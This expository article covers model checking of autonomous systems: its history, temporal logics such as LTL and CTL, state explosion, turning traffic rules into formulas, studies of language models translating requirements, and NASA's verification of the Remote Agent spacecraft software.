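# Model checking of autonomous systems and the origins of shield synthesis

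## What model checking is and where it came from

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system can ever behave in a way its designers want to rule out. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and a precise requirement, and a program called a model checker searches all the model's possible behaviour for a case that breaks the requirement. Researchers in the United States and France invented the method independently in the early 1980s, mainly for programs whose parts run at the same time, such as communication protocols. Engineers have since applied it to computer chips, device drivers, spacecraft, robots and self-driving cars.

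### What a search adds to testing

The usual way to find errors in a system is to run it and watch what happens. Testing finds many errors, but each test exercises only one course of events, so a clean result covers only the cases somebody thought to try. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted in Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*). Testing is least complete when several processes run concurrently. The order in which they act depends on timing that the tester does not control, so an error can appear once and never again under the same test.

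A cart rolls towards a wall. Its distance *d* from the wall is a whole number of cells from 0 to 5, and its speed *v* is a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step the cart raises its speed by 1, holds it or lowers it by 1, within that range, and then moves *v* cells towards the wall. The cart crashes if this would take *d* below 0. It starts at rest, five cells away.

A *state* gives the value of everything in the model that can change. For the cart, a state is a pair (*d*, *v*), so there are 6 × 4 = 24 states. A *transition system* consists of a set of states, the initial states, and the allowed steps between states. The cart's only initial state is (5, 0), and from (4, 1), for example, it can go to (2, 2), (3, 1) or (4, 0). A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows allowed steps.

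The cart has infinitely many runs, because it can stand still for any number of steps before it sets off, so testing cannot cover them all. But every run is made up of the same 24 states and 60 steps (two choices at speeds 0 and 3 and three at speeds 1 and 2, for each of six distances). A program that visits every state the cart can reach, and tries every step from each one, has therefore checked every way the cart could crash.

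"The cart never crashes" is a *safety property*, meaning that it requires something bad never to happen and that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The cart as described violates this property because it can go from (5, 0) to (4, 1) to (2, 2), speed up once more to 3, and hit the wall. The model checker returns such a run, called a *counterexample*, to the user. If the designer forbids speeds above 1 and makes the cart stop at distance 0, the search visits all 11 states that remain within reach and finds no crash, which proves that the property now holds.

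A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the cart reaching distance 0. Here the counterexample is a cart that stays at (5, 0) for ever. Watching the cart for a week would not show that it violates the requirement, because it might still move at the next step, but a search of the model finds the loop at once. In *Model Checking* (2009), the lecture they published after winning the Turing Award, the method's inventors Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis call counterexamples invaluable for debugging and report that some people use model checking only to find them.

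The proof applies only to the model. If the real cart skids on a wet floor and the model doesn't include skidding, the cart can crash even though the proof is valid. The requirement can also be wrong, so that a system satisfies it exactly but produces a result nobody wants. Emerson treats this as a separate issue, the "pleasantness problem", in *25 Years of Model Checking*, which Grumberg and Veith edited in 2008. No search can solve it, though he finds that the work of writing a formal requirement does a lot to expose it.

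### Proof by hand

Before 1981, the standard way to show that a program was correct was to prove it by hand, using methods set out by Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Each kind of instruction has a rule for what holds after it, given what held before, and the person writing the proof chains these rules together from the start of the program to the end. For every loop, they must also find an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats, and there is no set procedure for finding one. Susan Owicki and David Gries extended the approach to programs with several processes in 1976.

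Proving programs correct by hand was a success as theory. In practice, Emerson told Communications of the ACM, it led to papers of some 15 pages that proved half a page of program correct. In the volume by Grumberg and Veith, he compares the task to adding up 100,000 numbers of 1,000 digits each without a machine, which is elementary but which nobody could do reliably. He also complains that someone who fails to find a proof learns very little, since the program may be wrong or the person may not have been clever enough. For an engineer, this is probably the more serious problem. Most programs contain errors, so a method that can only confirm correct ones is of limited use.

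Engineers working on communication protocols had meanwhile used a cruder method. Gregor Bochmann described in 1978 how to explore all the global states that a protocol can reach, and Colin West built tools that did much the same. Gerard Holzmann's program Pan found its first real bug on 21 November 1980, in telephone switching software at AT&T. Clarke recalls that the people who did formal proofs largely ignored this work. The protocol engineers lacked a general language for requirements. They could easily check whether a protocol could get stuck, but Bochmann recalls that undesirable loops, the typical violation of a liveness property, were hard even to characterise.

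### Pnueli's proposal of 1977

Model checking uses the language of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Philosophers and linguists had developed it to study how people reason about time. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed using it to reason about computer programs, especially those with several processes.

Pnueli began with programs that the Floyd and Hoare tradition had left out, such as operating systems, which produce no final answer and should never halt. He reduced the correctness of such programs to two notions, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout every run, such as two processes never both being in a section of code reserved for one at a time. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow, such as the system answering every request. Earlier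 work had expressed these properties with explicit clock variables, which Pnueli thought far too powerful for the purpose, so he used a small part of an existing logic of tenses instead.

The proofs were still done by hand. To show that one small two-process program always lets a waiting process in, Pnueli needs several lemmas and follows both processes from location to location. Near the end, though, he shows that a mechanical procedure can decide such questions for systems with finitely many states. To check that *q* always follows *p*, the procedure deletes every state in which *q* holds and checks whether an infinite run can still start from a state in which *p* holds. If it can, the requirement fails. Pnueli counts only runs in which every process keeps getting its turn. In the cart example, with *q* as "distance 0", deleting those states leaves (5, 0) and its loop, the counterexample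 already given.

Pnueli's procedure for finite systems closely resembles model checking, and Clarke, rereading the section for the anniversary volume, asked whether Pnueli deserves the credit. Clarke found the procedure for simple eventualities very similar to one he later used himself. For arbitrary formulas, Pnueli showed only that a procedure exists, and Emerson points out that its running time would grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Pnueli also treated finite systems as a special case at the end of a paper about proof. The 1977 paper arguably contained the mathematical core of model checking, but it lacked an efficient algorithm for a whole logic and the idea that engineers should use search in place of proof.

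### Two inventions, 1981 and 1982

Edmund Clarke and his doctoral student Allen Emerson, at Harvard, arrived at model checking while working on a more ambitious goal, program synthesis, in which a computer derives a correct program from its requirement. Emerson disliked proof by hand so much that he wanted to avoid verification altogether. The paper that founded model checking, *Design and Synthesis of Synchronization Skeletons Using Branching Time Temporal Logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1981), presents synthesis first. It shows how to generate the part of a concurrent program that governs which process may proceed when. However, the procedure could take exponential time, and the user had to specify the program completely.

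The two men remember the turn to checking a little differently. Clarke dates it to January 1981, when he heard a conference talk on a temporal logic he had trouble understanding. He spent hours drawing small state graphs and working out which formulas held in them, often guessed wrong, and began to look for an algorithm to do it for him. He then realized that designers often specify protocols as state machines anyway, so the same algorithm would check real designs. In Emerson's telling, the check was already part of the synthesis work as a safeguard, since one could always test mechanically whether the program the method produced satisfied the formula. In both accounts, model checking began as a by-product of other work. The *In Memoriam* for Emerson from CAV, the field's main conference, describes even the appearance of the term as almost a historic accident. The word "model" is used here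 as in logic, where a structure is a model of a formula if the formula is true in it. Clarke considers it a mistake to read the name as referring to simplified replicas.

The 1981 paper added to Pnueli's work an algorithm for a logic that can distinguish what must happen from what can happen. The algorithm's running time grows only with the length of the formula times the square of the number of states. The paper also described an experimental program on a DEC 11/70 computer. An undergraduate had written the program, and it contained an error that surfaced while Clarke and Emerson were demonstrating it to Bochmann. Clarke and Emerson expected practical checking tools "in the near future" and practical synthesis only "in the long run".

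In France, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis developed essentially the same method. They described it in a technical report in June 1981 and presented it in Turin in April 1982. They too kept the model separate from the formula and computed the set of states in which the formula holds. Their tool, CESAR, checked a standard protocol for sending messages over an unreliable line. Their logic was slightly weaker, and they did not analyse how long the computation takes or handle fairness, the assumption that no process has to wait for ever. Clarke learned of their work only in late 1982 and considers it an independent discovery.

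Not everybody saw the point of model checking at first. Logicians of the period studied whether a formula is true in some structure or in all of them, and checking its truth in one given structure seemed too easy to be interesting. Clarke and colleagues recall that somebody called the idea "disorienting"; Dijkstra eventually granted that it was "an acceptable crutch". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) later recognised the field with the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Pnueli received it for 1996 for bringing temporal logic into computing, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared it for 2007. The 2007 citation, as read out in ACM's *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview* with Emerson, credits them with turning model checking into "a highly effective verification technology".

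### State explosion

The cart's 24 states fit on a page, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Two independent components with *k* states each have *k* × *k* states together, because any state of the first can occur with any state of the second. A system of *n* such components has up to *k*ⁿ states, since its rules may make some combinations unreachable. Ten carts on ten separate tracks have 24¹⁰ states, about 63 trillion. Clarke's 1982 model checker processed roughly 100 states a second, so it would have needed about 20,000 years to check them. Emerson gives the example of a bank with 100 cash machines of 10 states each, which together have 10¹⁰⁰ states.

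This exponential growth is called *state explosion*. Variables cause it as well as components. For example, a counter with *n* bits has 2ⁿ states. Clarke and colleagues note that, under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Much of the research since 1981 has focused on easier cases, many of which arise in practice.

### Autonomous machines

Pnueli listed programs that drive robots among the systems his definitions covered, though all his examples were ordinary programs. Robots are harder to check than protocols. A protocol follows rules that its designer wrote down and receives a small, known set of messages, whereas a delivery robot or self-driving car chooses its own actions among pedestrians, other vehicles and weather that nobody controls. The model has to include these surroundings. If it allows too few of their possible behaviours,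 the check misses real accidents, but if it allows too many, such as a pedestrian appearing directly in front of the bumper at any moment, no car can pass. Each additional road user also multiplies the number of states. According to Azaiez and colleagues, checking is also difficult because such machines combine the discrete steps of software with continuous physical motion, and because regulators may expect assurances that a formal result does not provide.

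Azaiez and colleagues selected 181 papers on formal methods for autonomous robots, published from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 use model checking and 18 use theorem proving, which descends from proof by hand. In 31 of the papers, the robot has at least one component based on machine learning or a similar technique. Such components rarely come with rules that an engineer could copy into a model.

A *shield*, an idea from 2015, is a component computed from the requirement and a model. It blocks or replaces any action that would lead to a violation and leaves the others alone. On the cart, it would permit every choice at (5, 0) but force braking at (2, 2), because holding the speed there leads to (0, 2), where every move runs the cart into the wall.

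To check an autonomous machine, an engineer first writes the requirement as a formula, then builds a model of the machine and its surroundings, and runs the check. The model includes real time, continuous motion and probabilities where the requirement depends on them. If the check finds a fault, or if the controller is too large or changes too often to check, the engineer can use the same formula and a model of the surroundings to compute a safe controller or a shield. Somebody then has to judge how much the result guarantees about the physical machine.

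## Writing the requirement as a formula

"The cart never crashes" is clear enough to a person, but a model checker needs a precise definition of which states count as a crash and which moments "never" covers. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of Pnueli's 1977 paper, makes both explicit.

A formula starts from *atomic propositions*, statements that are true or false in each state, such as *crash* or "*d* = 0". The usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine them, and four operators place them in time. At a given position in a run:

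- X *p* ("next") holds if *p* holds at the following position.
- G *p* ("always", from "globally") holds if *p* holds now and at every later position.
- F *p* ("eventually", from "finally") holds if *p* holds now or at some later position.
- *p* U *q* ("until") holds if *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every position before that.

A system satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first position of every run. Suppose the cart goes from (5, 0) to (4, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 0) and then stays there forever. On this run, G (*v* = 0) is false at the start because the cart moves, but F G (*v* = 0) is true because the cart eventually stops for good.

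| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The cart never crashes | G ¬*crash* |
| Every request is answered | G (*request* → F *answer*) |
| A light never goes from green to green without red | G ((*green* ∧ X ¬*green*) → X (¬*green* W *red*)) |
| A car keeps its distance until it has changed lane | *distance* U *changed* |

Even these short formulas involve choices. F includes the present, so an answer in the same step as the request is enough. One answer can also settle any number of earlier requests. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any later one.

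The formula for the light uses W, the *weak until*, which also holds if red never comes and the light stays off green, perhaps because it has broken down. Plain U requires the second event to happen, so a car that keeps its distance for ever but never changes lane violates the last formula. If the car may abandon the manoeuvre, the engineer should write W there too, which makes the requirement a pure safety property.

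### What must happen and what can happen

Clarke and Emerson's 1981 algorithm checked formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic that puts A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here") in front of each temporal operator. The corrected cart never exceeds speed 1 and stops when it reaches distance 0. For this cart, the CTL formula AG EF (*d* = 0) means that, wherever the cart is, it can still get to distance 0, which is true. The LTL formula F (*d* = 0) means that the cart does get there on every run. This is false, because the cart may stand at (5, 0) for ever.

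No LTL formula can replace the CTL one. A broken cart that can only stand at (5, 0) has a single run, which is also a run of the working cart, so any LTL formula true of the working cart is true of the broken one. But the broken cart cannot reach distance 0, so the CTL formula is false of it.

LTL and CTL work equally well for "the cart never crashes". CTL is better for requirements about what remains possible, such as a robot always being able to get back to its charger. LTL has the advantage that a formula can be tested on a single recorded or planned run, while a CTL formula may also depend on what else the machine could have done, which a recording doesn't show. LTL therefore suits cars, which have to check one planned manoeuvre at a time. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, found mostly LTL and its timed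 variants in the work they reviewed.

### An automaton that watches the run

A program can turn a safety formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the run one step at a time and stores only what matters for the requirement. For the traffic light, three states are enough. The table gives the automaton's next state for each colour it reads.

| Current state | Reads green | Reads yellow | Reads red |
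|---|---|---|---|
| Ready (start) | On green | Ready | Ready |
| On green | On green | Waiting for red | Ready |
| Waiting for red | **Violation** | Waiting for red | Ready |

A model checker runs this automaton alongside the model. It searches pairs of model and automaton states and reports a counterexample if it can reach the violation. There are at most three times as many pairs as model states. A monitor runs the same automaton alongside the real light and needs to store only the automaton's current state, however long the light has been on. A shield uses the automaton to determine, before the machine acts, which actions would lead to a violation.

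In *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, Lercher and Althoff (2024) compute the positions and speeds that a car could reach and discard those at which such an automaton has no permitted next step. Long formulas can be a problem because the automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula.

No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, so checkers use Büchi automata for these properties. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run passes through certain states infinitely often. The checker builds the automaton for the negated formula and looks for a run of the model that the automaton accepts, as Irani Liu and Althoff (2023) explain in *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles*. Any such run is a counterexample.

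A planned manoeuvre, however, ends after a few seconds. Lercher and Althoff require every obligation in the formula to be met before the plan ends. Others repeat the last state for ever. The two conventions can give different results. If *a* and *b* both hold in the last state, G (*a* → X *b*) fails under the first convention and can pass under the second.

### From traffic law to formula

Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, translated three rules of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into LTL. One of them forbids overtaking a vehicle on its right, except in congested traffic. Their formula is

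¬*congested* → G ¬(*b* ∧ X (*b* U (*r* U *f*)))

where *b*, *r* and *f* mean that the car is behind the other vehicle, to its right or in front of it.

Esterle and colleagues first replaced the legal term "overtaking" with a sequence of positions. They divide the free road around the other vehicle into four regions (front, behind, left and right), so that overtaking on the right means going from behind to right to front. The formula's two until operators leave open how long each stage takes. The *b* (behind) at the beginning distinguishes overtaking from merely passing. Without it, a car that was already in the right-hand lane and drew ahead would break the rule.

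Congestion was harder, because recognising it requires speeds and their states contain only positions. They assume that another part of the car signals congestion, for example when all other vehicles are slower than some threshold, which somebody else must choose. They also check the rule separately for each nearby vehicle. Because *congested* stands outside the G, only its value at the first step counts, so a car that begins its manoeuvre in a jam may overtake on the right after the jam has cleared.

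Esterle and colleagues tested the formula on eight short manoeuvres, and it rejected exactly the four that overtake on the right. They used the model checker NuSMV to check one planned manoeuvre at a time, which is closer to monitoring than to an exhaustive search. The four regions are also coarse, so a vehicle in the next lane counts as alongside even if it is 30 metres ahead.

The other two rules changed more when translated into formulas. The law forbids overtaking a vehicle that slows down or waits at a pedestrian crossing. The formula omits the condition about slowing down, which makes it stricter. The law also requires drivers to stop for pedestrians who are using a crossing or intend to. The formula instead forbids the car from ever being on a crossing in front of a pedestrian, and omits both the stopping and the pedestrian's intention.

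Many traffic rules contain quantities, which plain LTL can handle only by building them into propositions. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds deadlines. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, *slow* U[0,5] *stop* requires a car to slow down until it stops, and to stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured signals, so a speed limit becomes G[0,*T*] (*v* < *v*max) for a drive of length *T*. An STL formula also has a *robustness*, a number that measures how clearly a run satisfies or violates it. For the speed limit, this is the smallest margin during the drive. A car that peaks at 47 km/h in a 50 km/h zone scores 3, and one that reaches 56 scores −6. A planner can try to raise this number, which carries more information than a yes or no.

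According to Mehdipour and colleagues, most papers on formal methods for driving specify only safety properties, typically avoiding collisions, keeping clearance or staying in lane. They warn that "safety" here has its technical meaning from logic. "Always stay in lane" is a safety property, even though changing lanes is often safe.

### How formulas go wrong

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so G (*request* → F *answer*) holds in any model where no request ever arrives, perhaps because of a modeling mistake. Such a formula holds *vacuously*. The checker reports success with no sign of a problem, so the engineer has to run a second check, on G ¬*request*. If that also holds, the first result does not show that the system answers requests.

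A formula can also be impossible to violate in any model, sometimes because of one symbol. In *p* U *q*, *p* need not hold at the step where *q* first holds. Esterle and colleagues' definition mistakenly requires it to, which contradicts their own table of examples. Taken literally, their definition would make the overtaking rule impossible to violate, because a violation would require a car to be behind a vehicle and to its right at the same moment.

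Other formulas are too weak and rule out only some violations. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) discusses a requirement that permits manual override except under two named conditions. The language model GPT-5 mini produced a formula that permits override when neither condition holds. The formula is an implication, so when either condition does hold, it is true whatever the system does, and it therefore never forbids an override. This error also produces no warning. The surest way to find it is to write down a run that should fail and check whether it does.

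A formula that is too strong is less dangerous than one that is too weak, because the checker reports correct behaviour as a violation and somebody investigates. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft navigation system that must eventually select one of four computations after entering a certain mode. GPT-4o left out the "eventually", so its formula required the selection immediately. A correct system that takes a few steps to choose would produce a counterexample on the first check.

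Conflicting requirements are easy to detect if no run can satisfy them together. Andresel and colleagues gave their tool three sentences: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. A solver found the combination unsatisfiable and could identify the formulas responsible. Without the third sentence, it would have found no conflict, because a system that never receives a request satisfies the other two vacuously.

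Traffic rules more often conflict only in particular situations. "Stay in lane" and "keep clear of pedestrians" are compatible until a pedestrian stands in the lane. Irani Liu and Althoff's method can detect before planning that no way of driving satisfies all the rules, but somebody still has to decide which rule takes priority. Mehdipour and colleagues describe rankings that put clearance from pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit, but they find no consensus on how far cars should follow them.

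### Safe distance and blame

The lane-change formula in the first table contains the word *distance*, which means nothing to a checker until somebody supplies a number. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, derives the number from a worst case. The car in front, at speed *v*f, brakes as hard as it can, at *b*max. The car behind, at speed *v*r, needs a time *ρ* to react, may accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at *b*min or harder. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

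*d*min = *v*r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*r + *aρ*)² / 2*b*min − *v*f² / 2*b*max

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*min = 4 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s², the gap must be 56.5 metres. Raising *b*min to 6 m/s² reduces it to about 36 metres.

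RSS uses this distance to define blame. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within *ρ* and continue until the gap is safe again. A car that does so is not to blame for a crash. RSS has similar rules for cutting in and right of way. No car can guarantee G ¬*crash*, because others may drive into it, so the requirement becomes "always respond properly to danger", which a car can guarantee. A study by Bosch and Cariad likewise checks for a "blamable crash".

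Mehdipour and colleagues call RSS influential, but it has critics. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argued in 2019 that braking depends on slope, bends and road surface, all of which can change while a car is braking. Allowing for the worst case may require gaps too large for normal traffic, and in some situations no guarantee is possible. The idea of blame is also a problem, because whoever chooses *b*min partly decides who is at fault, a court may disagree, and a blameless car can still hit somebody.

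### Translation by language models

Formalising rules by hand requires experts, who have to redo the work when a law changes or a car crosses a border. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well language models can formalise rules. Reported accuracy ranges from 28% to 88%, largely because the groups used different sentences and standards of correctness.

Newcomb and Ochoa gave six language models 15 requirements from real specification documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. On the first try, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. A requirement's length did not reliably predict its difficulty. Every model correctly translated a long requirement about retrying a failed connection every time, because its wording closely matched the operators, but only 17% of the formulas for a short requirement about manual override were correct.

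Industrial requirements are often more deeply nested. Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions but often combined them wrongly, and it translated only 49 of the requirements correctly. In Ma and colleagues' method, the model breaks each sentence into a tree and fixed rules convert the tree into LTL. This method reached 88.4% accuracy.

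Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, report the lowest figure, on a collection of over 200,000 requirements from 13 fields. They trained a model using a checker that rejects formulas that are always true or can never be true. Of the model's output, 86% passed this check, but only 28% was equivalent to the reference formula.

Numbers and units add further errors. "Within half an hour, above 10,000 feet and at 200 knots or more" becomes F[0,1800] (*altitude* > 3048 ∧ *speed* ≥ 102.89) in seconds and metres. For *ReasonSTL* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues had people check translations of 100 English requirements into STL. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 53% correctly, as did their own much smaller model, which uses a calculator for the arithmetic. Writing a whole system description is harder still. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), GPT-5 wrote 26 specifications in TLA+,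 a language for describing complete systems. All 26 were grammatical, and 7 passed the model checker.

Some of the scores are probably too high. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) shows that tests overstate accuracy if they leave out the step of linking words to the system's propositions. Andresel and colleagues' small models, which a company can run on its own machines, scored 75% on 36 hard sentences, but 50% after the researchers removed stored examples that resembled the test sentences.

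For traffic law, a model must also identify when a rule applies. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, match 310 provisions of Chinese law to types of traffic situation. Without extra training, it found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For instance, it tended to match any provision mentioning traffic lights to intersections. Training it on a structured list of situations raised the share of proposed matches that were correct to 76%.

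Newer models will probably do better on all these tests, but part of the difficulty is that the sentences can be ambiguous. "Whenever *a* and *b* do not hold" can mean that both are false or that at least one is. When Andresel and colleagues accepted any plausible reading, accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. Only the person who wrote the requirement can settle which reading is right, and that person often can't read temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa think first-try accuracy probably matters most in industry, because choosing among several candidates would probably require some familiarity with temporal logic. The model's own explanations, or a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, can help with the choice. Of the roughly 117 wrong formulas in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, 23 could be true on a run that breaks the requirement, and a model checker would not have flagged them.

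## Building a model of the machine and its surroundings

A formula such as G ¬*crash* can be true of a model and false of the cart it describes. Before running a check, an engineer therefore has to decide which variables the model contains, which steps it allows and what the surroundings may do. In *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, a talk about work at NASA, Pecheur calls this "the tough job" and divides it into three parts. Translation rewrites the system in the model checker's language. Abstraction drops what the requirement does not depend on, such as the contents of messages. Simplification shrinks what remains, for example by modelling fewer processes or a smaller buffer.

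### What a model may leave out

In one example, a cart has a top speed of 2 and must brake whenever it is within two cells of the wall. Braking lowers its speed by 1 per step until it stops. A search of the cart's states visits 13 of them and finds no crash.

Now suppose the engineer leaves out the speed and records only the distance in each state. From distance 3 or more, the model has to let the cart move 0, 1 or 2 cells, because the cart could have any speed. From distance 2 or less, the model has to allow moves of 0 or 1. The checker reports a crash in which the cart goes from 5 to 3, then to 1, then to 0, and then into the wall. The real cart cannot do this, because it starts at rest and cannot cover two cells in its first step. It also reaches distance 0 at a speed of at most 1, and one more step of braking stops it. The counterexample is a *false alarm*, a run of the model that matches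 no run of the system.

The model without speed is still useful, because it contains every step of the real cart with the speed erased. Any real crash would therefore appear in it too. An *abstraction* is a simpler model that stands in for a detailed one, and it is *sound* for a safety property if it keeps every possible violation. To make sure of this, let *h* be the function that turns a detailed state into an abstract one, here *h*(*d*, *v*) = *d*. The abstraction is sound if it meets three conditions:

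- For every initial state *s* of the system, *h*(*s*) is an initial state of the model.
- For every step of the system from *s* to *s*′, the model has a step from *h*(*s*) to *h*(*s*′).
- For every state *s* that violates the property, *h*(*s*) violates it too.

If such a model has no violation, neither does the system. For example, the slow cart from the first section never exceeds speed 1 and stops at distance 0. Removing the speed from its model leaves 6 states instead of 11. None of them leads to a crash, which proves that the full cart cannot crash either. When the simplified model gives a false alarm, the engineer looks for the step that the real system cannot take and puts back the detail that rules it out.

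A model that allows too little is more dangerous. Suppose the designer lets the faster cart brake later, only at distance 1 or less, and the engineer models a brake that lowers the speed by 2 per step when the real one lowers it by only 1. In the model, any cart within a cell of the wall stops at once, so the check succeeds. The real cart goes from (5, 0) to (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 2), then brakes to speed 1 and hits the wall. The checker misses this crash because the model doesn't include the step in which the brake is too weak.

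An engineer who does not know whether the brake reduces the cart's speed by 1 or 2 can allow both in the model. A model is *nondeterministic* where it permits more than one next state. With both strengths allowed, the checker finds that the late-braking cart can crash and still proves the early-braking cart safe.

Extra behaviour in the model is harmless only if the requirement covers all runs, as every LTL formula does. It can make a CTL formula about what remains possible, such as AG EF (*d* = 0), true of the model but false of the system. A smaller model that leaves behaviour out can still be useful for finding crashes. If every run of the model is also a run of the system, any crash in the model can also happen in the system, but finding no crash doesn't rule one out in the omitted runs.

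### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent was the first artificial-intelligence software to control a spacecraft in flight. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built it for the probe Deep Space 1. One component made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that a team at Ames checked the core of the Executive with the model checker SPIN in April and May 1997, while the software was still in development.

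Tasks in the Executive can conflict, as when one needs a camera on and another needs it off. Each task therefore uses a shared table to lock the properties it depends on, and a database records which properties hold on the spacecraft. A background process, the daemon, wakes whenever the table or the database changes and compares the two. If a locked property has failed, the daemon makes sure the tasks relying on it stop.

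The team kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and limited the number of tasks and properties. This reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP code to 500 lines of PROMELA, SPIN's modelling language. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. One requirement was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The other had the form G (*broken* → F *informed*), meaning that if a locked property fails, every task relying on it is eventually notified and stops.

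SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states per run, in at most 20 seconds and 7 megabytes of memory. The work uncovered five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program execute some code twice. The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

One error occurred when the daemon went to sleep. Every event has a counter that rises when the event occurs, and the daemon looks at the counters before it sleeps, so that it does not miss anything that happened while it was busy. This precaution fails if things happen in the following order:

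1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds them consistent.
2. It looks at the counters, finds them unchanged and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a property fails. The counter rises and a signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet waiting for it.
4. The daemon goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already passed.

This is a *race condition*, an error that depends on the order in which concurrent processes act. The team proposed a critical section, which keeps other processes from acting after the daemon checks the counters and before it sleeps. A test will rarely trigger the error because this gap is so short, but a model checker tries every order.

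The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning, the flight team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The same race had occurred in a different part of the Executive, where two tasks took turns waking each other. The first task checked its counter, found no new event and decided to wait. The second task's signal arrived just before the first fell asleep, so the first task missed it. The second task then waited for a signal that only the first could send, which left both tasks stuck in *deadlock*. This deadlock had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground.

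The flight team found the cause the same day and completed the experiment on Friday. The team also wrote a patch, but those running the mission decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had been tested too little and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. The 1997 study could not have prevented the failure, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. The study was also a trial of the method, and nobody had the resources to check the whole Executive.

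The group at Ames then tried to find out whether it could have caught the deadlock before the flight. It received the source code on Friday and gave itself until Monday, without contact with the people who had solved the problem. It knew only that the failure involved communication between a planning process and an Executive process. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. By Sunday morning, the others had written a small model in Java without knowing where the suspected error was. They translated the model into PROMELA with Java PathFinder, which the group had developed for this purpose since the first study, and used SPIN to find the deadlock.

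This repeat was only partly blind, because people on both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. It is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion within days, but weaker evidence that one would find such an error in code nobody suspects.

Neither study proved that its abstractions were sound. All the errors that the 1997 team found in its model were also in the LISP code, but the model may have hidden others. In 1999, the group kept the event counters finite by having them count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If three signals arrived between two checks of a counter, it would seem unchanged, and the task in the model would go to sleep when the real task would have kept running.

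A tool from the same group replaces the counters with true-or-false statements such as "the task's count equals the event's count". If this statement is true when the event occurs, it becomes false. If it is false and the tool cannot work out its new value, the model allows both values. An automatic prover justifies each replacement, so the result is sound, but the user has to choose the statements, and a poor choice leaves a model too coarse to prove anything.

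### From code, designs and robot software

Writing a model by hand works for any system, but it takes an expert weeks, and the modeller can misread the code or leave out something that matters. Extracting the model from the code avoids most of the hand copying. Java PathFinder, which took eight months to write, handled a large part of Java but not LISP, so the Ames group still had to translate the Remote Agent's code into Java by hand. An extracted model also keeps the program's details and usually needs abstraction before a checker can finish. Engineers at Bosch and Cariad have since extracted models from C++ code for driving.

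Some systems already contain a model. Livingstone, a component of the Remote Agent, diagnosed faults using a description of the spacecraft's parts and how each could fail. Pecheur and a colleague automatically translated such descriptions into the language of the model checker SMV, which was easy because the two languages are similar. However, Pecheur warns that a correct description and a correct reasoning program can still fail when combined, for instance by not recognising a fault.

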